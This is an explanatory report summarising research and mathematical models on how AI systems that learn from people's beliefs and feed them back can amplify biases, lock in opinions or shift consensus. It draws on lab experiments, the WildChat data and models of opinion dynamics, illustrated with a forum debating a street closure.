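Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, built most of this loop in the laboratory. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second per set and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" slightly more than half the time.

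The researchers trained an image-recognition program on the 5,000 answers and tested it on new faces. Another 50 people then did the task, first alone and then with the program's answers. In a parallel version, people took the program's place, seeing the first group's answers and judging new faces. Another 50 people saw their judgements.

| Step | "More sad" answers with the AI in the chain | "More sad" answers with only people |
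|---|---|---|
| First group, judging alone | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| The AI or the people who learned from the first group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New people, judging alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| The same new people, after starting to see the answers of the AI or the other people | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The new people judged each set of faces before they saw the program's answer, so they were not simply copying it. They had learned the bias, which grew from 50.7% in the first 50 rounds to 61.4% in the last 50. The small rise in the human chain could easily be due to chance.

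The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When a person's answer is hard to predict from the faces, a program makes the fewest errors by guessing the more common answer. The researchers confirmed this by training the program on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", after which it answered "more sad" every time. When they instead trained it on correct answers with only 3% switched to produce the same imbalance, its bias stayed at 3%.

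Something similar could happen on a forum that is split 53 to 47 over the High Street. If its system had to give one verdict, it might give the majority's view every time, and readers would never learn how close the split was. A language model can describe the split instead, so the exaggeration isn't inevitable.

People also gave more weight to answers they believed came from an AI. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI but in 11% of disagreements with people. When the researchers told participants that the AI's answers came from a person, the participants' learned bias fell from 6.4 percentage points to 3.9. When the researchers presented people's answers as an AI's, the learned bias rose from 0.9 points to 2.5.

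The same kind of learning can make people more accurate. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised their estimates by about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had influenced them equally. Members of a forum might likewise fail to notice how much a biased system had affected them.

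A third experiment came closer to measuring social opinions. Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. Participants then chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

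None of these tasks involved a question on which people had settled views or took sides. The researchers also did not train a second AI on the answers of people the first had influenced, so the feedback loop ran only once.

### Counting one's own opinion twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use a mathematical model to work out what happens when an AI repeatedly learns beliefs from its users and returns them. In the model, a group of N participants, made up of one AI and its N − 1 human users, tries to estimate an unknown number, such as the average change in shops' takings after a street closes to cars.

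In each round, every participant makes a new measurement, which is right on average but contains random error. A participant's private estimate is the average of their own measurements. The precision of this estimate (1 divided by its variance) measures how confident they should be in it, and it grows with every measurement.

The members also tell the AI their overall belief and how precise they think it is. The AI combines these reports and tells everyone the result. Each participant then updates by two rules:

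- new precision = private precision + the sum of (trust × reported precision) over the participants they listen to
- new estimate = the average of their private estimate and the reported estimates, weighted by the same amounts of precision

The AI's trust in each member is λ1, and each member's trust in the AI is λ2. A trust of 1 means accepting the reported precision in full, and a trust of 0.2 means counting a fifth of it. Members listen only to the AI.

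Members mistakenly treat the AI's report as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told the AI earlier. The AI makes the same mistake with the members' reports, which already contain what it told them.

For example, suppose each of 29 members has made 10 measurements, the AI has made none, and nobody makes any more. If trust is 0.2 in both directions, the AI counts each member's 10 measurements as 2, which gives it 58 in total. Each member counts those 58 as 11.6 and adds them to their own 10. This first round mostly helps, since nearly all of the 11.6 comes from other people's measurements. But each member now reports a confidence of 21.6 measurements, and the AI counts the same evidence again.

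| Exchanges between the members and the AI | Each member's confidence, in measurements, with trust of 0.2 | With trust of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 21.6 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 90 | 26.6 |
| 10 | 257 | 28.5 |
| 20 | 1,348 | 28.8 |

The whole group has only 290 measurements. With trust of 0.2, each member's confidence passes 290 after 11 exchanges and keeps rising, but with trust of 0.15 it levels off at about 29.

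### The condition for lock-in

The two columns behave differently because of what happens to old confidence on each trip from the members to the AI and back. The trip multiplies it by (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group locks in a false estimate if

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

In a group of 30, trust of 0.2 in both directions gives 29 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.16, so the group locks in. Trust of 0.15 gives 29 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.65, so the group's estimate approaches the truth. Above the threshold, the returned confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add to it at a steady rate and eventually make no difference. Each member's private estimate still approaches the truth, but the member gives it almost no weight.

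"False" here means only that the estimate never becomes exactly right. For the group of 30 with trust of 0.2, the equations imply that the final estimate is typically off by about 4% of the error in a single measurement, which is as accurate as a perfect average of about 550 measurements. Such a group would have the right answer for most purposes but be far too confident in it.

Lock-in does more damage when the early measurements are all wrong in the same direction. The model excludes this case because its measurements are right on average. Suppose the cyclists rely on a flawed survey for the first ten rounds, which makes every measurement 10 points too high, and all later measurements are sound. With trust of 0.2, the first ten rounds keep about half the weight in the final estimate, so the group's estimate stays about 5 points too high permanently. With trust of 0.15, the error would gradually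 disappear.

Qiu and colleagues extend the result to cases where trust varies between members and changes slowly. They multiply the AI's trust in each member by that member's trust in the AI, and the group locks in if the sum of these products stays above 1. People who read answers but never post add nothing to the sum. If only 10 of the 29 members posted, and trust was 0.2 in both directions, the sum would be 0.4 and the loop would die away. If trust between the posters and the AI were high enough to sustain the loop, the posters would still influence the silent members.

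### Does a larger group lock in more easily?

Under the formula, large groups need very little trust for lock-in to occur. With 100 members, trust must exceed 0.1 in both directions, and with 10,000 members it must exceed only 0.01. A popular system would therefore risk lock-in even if its users barely believed it.

But the result depends on the assumption that the AI adds up its members' confidence. If it averages their confidence instead, each member's share of its attention shrinks as the group grows, so λ1 becomes 1 / (N − 1). The condition is then

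(N − 1) × (1 / (N − 1)) × λ2 = λ2 > 1

Lock-in no longer depends on the size of the group, and now occurs only if members treat the AI's answers as more certain than the AI reports. In the example with 10 measurements per member and trust of 0.2, a member's confidence would level off at the equivalent of 12.5 measurements, whether the group had 29 members or 29,000.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote, noting that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. For example, a poll of millions may sway a reader less than a talk with a few friends.

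An AI that averages people's confidence loses information, since 29 people who have looked into a question separately know more than one. Adding up their reports works when the evidence is independent, but not when it already reflects the AI's own earlier answers. The best system would therefore remove its own contribution from the reports before adding them up.

It is unclear which method a real answering system resembles. Language models don't keep a running total of confidence. A system that writes "members overwhelmingly agree" because it found hundreds of similar posts is closer to adding, and one that describes the typical view is closer to averaging. A system that retrieves five passages can learn from at most five authors per answer, however large the forum. At trust of 0.2, five authors give a product of 0.2. No estimates of λ1 or λ2 appear to exist for any real system.

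The smallest case is a personalised assistant, with one user and one AI. Lock-in then requires λ1 × λ2 to exceed 1, so at least one of them must take the other's belief as more certain than reported. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes how trust might rise that high through a "trust trap". An assistant that closely matches its user earns trust, so the user relies on it more, and the assistant's influence then holds the user to preferences it learned in the past.

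### Can people discount what comes back to them?

The loop also weakens if members realise that an answer repeats what they have already said, but experiments on repeated information suggest that many people won't notice. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) had participants form estimates from several reports, some of which repeated the same underlying information. They scored each participant from 0 (fully corrected for the repetition) to 1 (treated every report as new).

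The median score was 0.68, and it was still 0.65 when participants stood to earn about twice as much. In a simpler version of the task, the median was 0.00, although people varied widely. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that complexity is a major cause of the mistake. A member who sees their own sentence quoted under their name faces the simple version, but one who reads "many cyclists believe that shops benefit" can't tell whether that includes their own post, or the posts of people who read an earlier answer.

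Developers could teach the AI to make the correction. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on synthetic reports that stated whether each one contained a new observation or repeated an old one. After ordinary training, eight repetitions of the same observation shifted a model's belief by about the equivalent of a change from 50% to 73%. Training that penalised such shifts reduced this to about the equivalent of a change from 50% to 52% or 53%. The models still responded to new evidence.

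The experiment had no human participants, and every report was labeled with its origin. Forum posts rarely have such labels, and a member who learned something from the system last month may not remember where it came from, let alone mention it.

A forum could instead break the loop by having the system ask members to record their view before showing an answer, and learn only from those records. In the lock-in model, if members told the AI only what they had found out for themselves, its answers would never return to it, and no amount of trust would cause lock-in. Each of the 29 members would go from 10 measurements to 21.6 and stay there. Asking first would work best on new questions, since on old ones members may already have read an answer, or a post based on one.

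### A hundred simulated members

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 members of a group as well as an "authority" whom the members consulted. The members' opinions concerned four posts from r/ChangeMyView:

- Public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's election in 2016.
- Population decline is good for future generations.
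- *Citizens United*, the US Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on political spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics.
- The judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

In each round, the authority read opinions from the group and stated a view, and the members then updated their own. The members believed that the authority was an expert, but all its views came from the group. Another language model scored every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

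On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, they began in two camps with an average close to 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. Eight runs with different topics and starting opinions gave similar results.

One exchange in the published transcripts shows double counting. A simulated member thought Ginsburg's decision was selfish, and the authority gave the same opinion in the same words. The member described this as "confirmation" and adopted the stronger view that Ginsburg had failed her ideals.

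The instructions probably caused much of the convergence. Members were told to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which discouraged them from settling in the middle. The authority was told to choose one of the existing beliefs, so it could not report that the group was divided, which would be a serious flaw in a real system.

Simulated members may also agree more readily than people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studied groups made up entirely of language models, in which others' earlier choices influenced each new choice. It also cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost variety, while groups that mixed people and AI kept more of it.

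The simulation also gave members no new evidence. It therefore shows opinions converging, but not whether they would persist despite contrary evidence, as lock-in requires. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include such evidence.

### A year of conversations with ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop among real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and several versions of ChatGPT. The conversations took place over about a year on a website that offered access to OpenAI's models. The researchers reasoned that each new version had learned from more recent human writing, some of which earlier versions had influenced. If the loop narrows people's ideas, the variety of ideas in users' messages should start to fall faster when a new version comes out.

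The researchers used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup", and arranged them in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch that contained both. "Bike lane" and "bus lane" might share a small branch, while "bike lane" and "baptism" might have no branch in common smaller than the whole tree.

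The measure runs from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. It is logarithmic, so in a tree of 10,000 concepts, a set in which every pair shared a branch of 100 concepts would score 0.5. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion, about 2.5% of the total.

| What the researchers examined | Diversity of moral, political and religious concepts |
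|---|---|
| Messages to GPT-4 over the year | Fell |
| Messages to GPT-3.5 over the year | Rose |
| The trend after each of three changes of version | Turned downwards each time |
| The most active 1% of users, after changes of version | Fell, but not by a statistically significant amount |

The downward turns are the best evidence for the hypothesis. Most things that affect what people talk about, such as the seasons or the gradual spread of chatbots, change smoothly, so they shouldn't suddenly change the trend on the day the website switches model versions. But other measures of diversity gave less consistent results. After the last GPT-3.5 switch, one measure turned upwards and several others showed no significant fall. Among the most active users, all six measures turned downwards, and two of the falls were significant.

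The rise in diversity with GPT-3.5 is hard to reconcile with simple narrowing. When the researchers included every concept instead of only the moral, political and religious ones, diversity fell for both models. Diversity increased with use among light users of ChatGPT, perhaps because newcomers gradually discover more things to do with it, but tended to decrease among heavy users.

A change in who used the website, or what they used it for, could produce the same downward turns. A new version may attract programmers or students on the day it arrives, or lead people to move some tasks from one model to another. Following the same individuals guards against a change in who was using the website, but those individuals were unusually heavy users and could still have changed what they used the chatbot for. A new version also differs in its skills, its style and what it refuses to discuss, any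 of which could change people's questions without a feedback loop.

More fundamentally, the study measured the diversity of concepts, not of beliefs. If all ten cyclists asked ChatGPT about the High Street closure, this diversity would be low, although their opinions ranged from 20 to 80. If they all favoured the closure but one asked about shops, another about accidents and a third about air pollution, diversity would be higher. A fall in this measure could mean people are discussing fewer subjects while disagreeing as much as ever.

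Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. They suggest that an AI company could run a better test by randomly varying what users see, and that outside researchers could do so with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. Researchers could also ask users about their opinions to find out whether those had narrowed.

### Words that people pick up from chatbots

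The evidence is better for one part of the loop, in which an AI's output becomes part of what people say themselves. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tracked words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". They used 824,634 podcast episodes, mainly of unscripted conversation, because such words in writing may come straight from the chatbot.

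They compared each word with a mixture of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than this comparison predicted (95% interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar trend in machine learning conference talks, although speakers often prepare those in writing.

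Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. Without telling the players, the researchers had the chatbot use one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

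The study is weak evidence that opinions spread in the same way as word choices, because changing one's mind about a street closure may mean losing an argument or disagreeing with friends, while switching from "cup" to "mug" has no such consequences. It does show that people can pick up an AI's verbal habits without noticing, so even text written without AI is no longer entirely independent of it.

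This limits what a forum could achieve by keeping a copy of its archive from before the system arrived, or by removing posts that an AI had written. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that such steps can protect the data but can't make people's later behaviour independent of AI again. The paper describes the long-term effects as unknown. They will depend partly on how many people take AI advice, how closely they follow it and how similar different systems' answers are.

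More encouragingly, the use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then dropped, to 15% below the expected level in science and technology and 35% below in a general sample. By then, people had begun to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Some other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed common. People can evidently abandon a habit once they associate it with AI, but an opinion that came from AI is harder to recognise, because a member who came to support the High Street closure after reading an AI answer may sound just like one who had always supported it.

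## A model of an AI trained on a population's beliefs: when it helps and when it misleads

An AI that learns a group's beliefs and repeats them to the group can make those beliefs more accurate. If some members have more influence than their knowledge justifies, the system could correct the imbalance by giving the others more weight. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when this happens. In the paper's model, a system that retrains quickly can't be set up to help in every plausible group, and specialised systems do better than one general system. The paper is theoretical and was released as a working paper without peer review.

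### The DeGroot rule

The model starts from a rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each person's belief is a number. In every round, each person replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to:

new belief of member i = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ × belief of member j

Here Tᵢⱼ is the share of member i's attention that goes to member j, and each member's shares add up to 1. If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or indirectly, and a technical condition rules out endless cycling, all beliefs converge to one number, the consensus.

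Suppose the ten cyclists are estimating what percentage of High Street shoppers arrive without a car. Two believe 80 and eight believe 50, and all ten estimates are equally reliable, so the best combined estimate is their average, 56. If all ten give everyone's estimate equal weight, they reach 56 after one round. But if each gives half the weight to one popular member who believes 50, and divides the other half equally among all ten, they settle on 53.

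Adding members would not remove this error if the popular member kept half of everyone's attention. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) cites Golub and Jackson's general result that, under this rule, a large group converges to the truth only if no single member stays too influential as the group grows.

### Adding the AI

Acemoglu and colleagues add an aggregator, a system that combines the members' beliefs into one number and shows it to them. Two further rules describe it:

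- new AI output = ρ × old AI output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of members' beliefs
- new belief = (1 − β) × average belief of the people the member listens to + β × AI output

Three settings determine what the AI does to the group:

- The training weights are the weights in the AI's average. A member who writes more, or whom the developers favour, has a larger weight.
- The refresh parameter, ρ, is the share of its old output that the AI keeps in each round. A low value means fast retraining.
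- Reliance, β, is the weight a member gives to the AI's output, and it can differ between members.

The learning gap is the distance between the group's final consensus and the simple average of the members' starting estimates. The AI helps if it makes this gap smaller. A gap of zero means the group has used all its evidence well, but the group could still be wrong if everyone started from the same flawed survey.

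### Two members who write most of the posts

Suppose the two cyclists who believe 80 write so much that they supply 60% of the training weight. The AI's first output is then 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68, while the members, who listen to everyone equally, have reached 56. With reliance of 0.2 and a refresh parameter of 0.8, the members and the AI each move a fifth of the way towards the other in each round.

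| Round | Members' belief | AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0 | 68.0 |
| 2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| 3 | 59.8 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 63.3 |
| Final | 62.0 | 62.0 |

For a group that listens to everyone equally, the final belief is a weighted average of the two starting points:

final belief = (β × 68 + (1 − ρ) × 56) / (β + 1 − ρ) = (0.2 × 68 + 0.2 × 56) / 0.4 = 62

The learning gap has grown from 0 to 6. The two prolific members make up a fifth of the group, but their starting beliefs now account for 40% of the consensus. In a forum of 10,000 members, two people who supplied 60% of the training weight would still account for about 30% of the consensus. They would have the lasting influence that Golub and Jackson's condition rules out, even if no member gave them any special attention.

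Slower retraining makes this error worse. The group settles at 59.4 with a refresh parameter of 0.5 and at 65.6 with 0.95, because the AI keeps repeating its lopsided first output. The example therefore shows the influence of prolific members. It does not show the paper's result about speed, which concerns groups that listen mostly to themselves. The members had already reached the right average, so the AI had nothing to correct.

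### Two groups that listen mostly to themselves

Now suppose the forum has 100 members in the same proportions, so 80 believe 50 and 20 believe 80. Two members are ten times as likely to be in contact if they belong to the same group, and each member listens equally to all their contacts. On average, majority members then give 98% of their attention to their own group, while minority members give 71% to theirs.

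The minority hears much more from the majority than the majority hears from the minority. The majority makes up 80% of the members but has 92% of the influence on the consensus, so without AI the consensus is 52.4, while the simple average is still 56. An AI could help by giving the minority more influence.

The next table applies the paper's formula to this forum, with reliance of 0.05 for everyone and a refresh parameter of 0.8. The closer a number is to 56, the better the group has used its evidence.

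| How much likelier contact is within a group | Without AI | Minority has 60% of the training weight | Minority has 20%, its share of members | Minority has 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 56.0 | 58.4 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| 10 times | 52.4 | 56.7 | 53.4 | 52.1 |
| 100 times | 51.8 | 62.0 | 54.5 | 51.6 |

Giving the majority more weight in training adds to its excess influence, because members of the minority already hear a lot from the majority and the AI then repeats the majority's view to them. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the majority's training weight exceeds a threshold, the AI always widens the learning gap, and the gap grows as the groups become more separate. When one group is four times as large as the other, the threshold is 16/17, or about 94%.

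Favouring the minority works only in the middle row. If the groups mix freely, the majority has no excess influence, so the extra weight creates an error. If the groups hardly talk, most of what each learns about the other comes through the AI, and the AI's training weights largely determine the outcome. Whether the correction helps also depends on how much people use the system. With reliance of 0.2 instead of 0.05, giving the minority 60% of the weight makes the group less accurate in all three rows.

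Matching the training weights to the sizes of the groups is safe if both groups rely on the AI equally. The majority's final influence then lies between its influence without AI and its training weight. But one group may use the system much more than the other, and matching may then be unsafe.

### Why fast retraining leaves no reliable weights

Suppose only the minority uses the AI, with reliance of 0.5, and contact is again ten times more likely within a group than between groups. The training weights match the group sizes, and the AI retrains fast, with a refresh parameter of 0.2. The AI then brings the majority's view to the minority but not the reverse. The consensus falls to 51.7, which is worse than the 52.4 the population would reach without AI. If only the majority uses the AI, the consensus is 56.4, which is nearly perfect.

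Developers who don't know which group will use the AI need to give the majority a training weight that helps in both cases. The table shows which weights would do so.

| Retraining | Helps if only the minority uses the AI | Helps if only the majority uses it | Helps in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (refresh parameter 0.2) | 0–51% | 63–96% | None |
| Slow (refresh parameter 0.95) | 34–86% | 67–93% | 67–86% |

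A fast system replaces members' original beliefs with what they believe after talking mostly to their own group and reading the AI's earlier answers, so the result depends heavily on who talks to whom and who uses the AI. A slow system preserves more of the original beliefs. If it hardly changed at all, the group would eventually adopt its first output, and only the training weights would matter. The same effect made slow retraining harmful in the group of ten, where the first output was lopsided.

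Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They look for weights that improve on having no AI across a wide range of separation between the groups and for every pattern of reliance. A usable range of such weights exists when the refresh parameter is above a threshold, but not when it is below. The threshold depends on the groups but is never below 0.5. The proof assumes strong separation. For example, if one group is four times as large as the other, contact within groups must always be more than 8 times as likely as contact between them, and the range considered must extend beyond 80 times as likely. The researchers chose these conditions to simplify the proof, and the result may also hold under milder ones.

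Weights fail this test if they do harm in even one of the situations considered, so the theorem does not show that fast systems mislead most groups. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that if developers know how separate the groups are and how much each relies on the AI, some weights always help. A forum can learn from its logs who uses its system, but measuring whom members listen to would be harder.

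In the model, whether an AI is fast or slow depends on how quickly members influence each other. A system that searches this morning's posts is probably fast. The AISafety.info chatbot is slow if its database is as old as the public copy of its texts was in 2024 and people in the field discuss the questions more often than the database changes.

### One general system or several specialised ones

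Acemoglu and colleagues also consider groups that know about different things. Suppose the forum's 80 commuters know how dangerous the High Street is for cyclists, and its 20 shopkeepers know how the closure affected sales. A local aggregator learns about each topic only from the group with first-hand knowledge, while a global one uses the same training weights for both topics. The researchers' examples of local aggregators include newspapers, professional bodies and AI models trained for a particular field.

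In the model, the true answer to each question is 1, and people who know nothing about it start at 0. The table shows a case in which contact is ten times more likely within groups than between them and the refresh parameter is 0.8. Members' reliance on the global system is 0.2. Their reliance on a local system is 0.3 if it covers their own group's topic and 0.1 if it covers the other group's.

| System | Final belief on the commuters' topic | Final belief on the shopkeepers' topic |
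|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| One global system, with weights that match group sizes | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Two local systems | 0.98 | 0.62 |

The global system's two results always add up to 1, so a gain on one topic means an equal loss on the other. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local systems produce better results on both topics than having no AI, and that replacing them with a global system worsens the result on at least one topic.

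Part of this advantage comes from how the model treats ignorance. The model represents a commuter who knows nothing about shop sales as believing 0, and the global system learns from that 0 as if it were evidence. Real people who know nothing about a topic often write nothing about it. The global system must also use the same weights for every topic, whereas a search for posts about shop sales would probably find more posts by shopkeepers.

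Even though a community's own system is local compared with ChatGPT, it is global in the model's sense if it pools all the forum's posts, from commuters and shopkeepers alike, without regard to who knows what. A local system would identify who has first-hand knowledge of each question and, for example, give shopkeepers' posts more weight on sales. This is harder on a question such as how dangerous AI is, because members disagree about who the experts are.

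The AISafety.info chatbot draws on writings by people in the field, so it comes closer to a local system on technical questions. But it was first intended for newcomers, whereas the model assumes that the informed group relies on its local system more than outsiders do. That assumption may matter little, since the final belief about sales rises from 0.62 to 0.69 if the commuters rely on the shopkeepers' system at 0.3 and the shopkeepers rely on it at only 0.1.

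### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, group members get all their evidence at the start. On a real forum, a new survey of shop sales could appear at any time, and an AI that is retrained slowly would take longer to reflect it. With a refresh parameter of 0.95, an old output still has 60% of its weight after ten rounds, while with 0.2 it has almost none. Slow retraining therefore works better for questions on which the evidence rarely changes. In the lock-in model, by contrast, members kept collecting evidence but could still get stuck because they counted old evidence twice.

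The AI could also affect how much new evidence people collect. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, models people who put less effort into learning when an AI gives them good personal advice. If effort falls easily enough and the advice is accurate enough, the community's shared knowledge can eventually disappear, even though each person still gets good advice. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarises the danger as AI replacing the human effort that sustains a community's knowledge. The fall in questions on Stack Overflow fits this concern, but it doesn't show that programmers learn less.

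In the same model, people always benefit from better pooling of the knowledge they produced themselves. This favours a community answering system that makes a human-written archive easier to use. The results on fast retraining concern a different case, in which an AI learns from beliefs it has already influenced.

Treating a belief as a single number suits a factual question about shoppers, but not the question of whether the city should close the street. An opinion on the closure has no correct value, so the learning gap can't measure whether the AI helped. The AI in the model can also report only one number, whereas a language model could describe how opinion is divided.

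The DeGroot rule also predicts that everyone ends up agreeing, which seldom happens on a real forum. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which Tsirtsis and colleagues used to study AI editing, is closer to what happens on forums because it allows disagreement to last. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a claim by Friedkin and Bullo that this is the only such model researchers have tested in a sustained series of experiments with people. Friedkin helped create the model, so he is not a neutral judge.

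Reliance on the AI is unlikely to stay fixed either. A shopkeeper who sees the AI make a mistake about their own street may stop using it, and a member who finds it accurate may use it more. In *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs*, Oktar and Lombrozo review evidence that people sometimes conform to collected opinions, sometimes learn from them and sometimes ignore them. If the ten cyclists in the first example had stopped using the AI after round 3, they would have stayed at 59.8 instead of reaching 62. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest letting reliance vary in future models and testing the effect of training weights in experiments.

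### Predictions that reduce disagreement

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, members reach a consensus with or without AI, and the AI changes only where it lies. Researchers in Tübingen instead studied whether an AI could create agreement in a group that would otherwise stay divided. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, model a platform that predicts each person's opinion and shows them content to match. Their model repeats three steps:

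1. Each person starts from a mixture of their original opinion and the platform's prediction. The weight on the prediction is their reliance on the platform.
2. People influence each other under the Friedkin-Johnsen model but keep some weight on the opinion they started the period with.
3. The platform observes the resulting opinions and uses them for its next predictions.

Even a perfectly accurate prediction, which shows people only what they already think, reduces the influence of their original opinions. Their current opinions have already moved a little towards other people's, and the platform makes these current opinions part of the starting point for the next discussion.

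Suppose the ten cyclists have their original opinions about the street closure, from 20 to 80 with an average of 50, and everyone listens to everyone else equally. Each period of discussion moves them one fifth of the way to the average. The table shows how far apart they end up with a platform that predicts each member's own opinion and with one that shows everyone the group's average.

| Reliance on the platform | Mean distance from the average: personal predictions | Mean distance from the average: same answer for everyone |
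|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 0.5 | 10.7 | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The average stays at 50, but the mean distance shrinks from its original 16. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner prove that the spread narrows as reliance rises if predictions are perfect, everyone has the same number of contacts, and everyone is equally open to influence. Opinions approach full consensus only as reliance approaches 1. A community answering system usually more closely resembles the platform that gives everyone the same answer, and that platform narrows opinions faster in this example.

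Members here influence each other, unlike in the earlier table of tailored answers, so discussion is what narrows the range of opinions, and the platform carries that effect into the next period.

The researchers also took a network of 2,163 users of Pokec, a social network, estimated their initial opinions about smoking from their profiles, and simulated how those opinions would change. They retrained four kinds of prediction program 30 times, and the spread of opinions shrank almost to zero with all of them. But the simulated users gave the platform's predictions about 90% of the weight on average, much more than most people are likely to give a forum's system.

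A platform can also connect people who never talk. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who buys a laptop after viewing five products, which leads Amazon to recommend it to a stranger who views the same five. In the model, the platform can't observe some people's opinions, so it shows those people the average of the opinions it can observe. Their opinions then depend on the observed ones, even if they ignore what others say. Forum members who read the system's answers but never post would be in a similar position.

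The platform also influences people who don't use it. If the platform keeps pushing one person towards a fixed opinion, that person influences others, and the platform then repeats their changed opinions back to them. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner prove that, in a group where everyone is connected, the effect on a person who ignores the platform grows as the others rely on it more.

These results depend on the platform trying to predict opinions accurately. *Social Learning under Platform Influence* (2022) models a platform that recommends different content to different people. In that model, the outcome can depend on the opinions people start with, and disagreement can persist. A forum whose system remembers its users might therefore stay divided.
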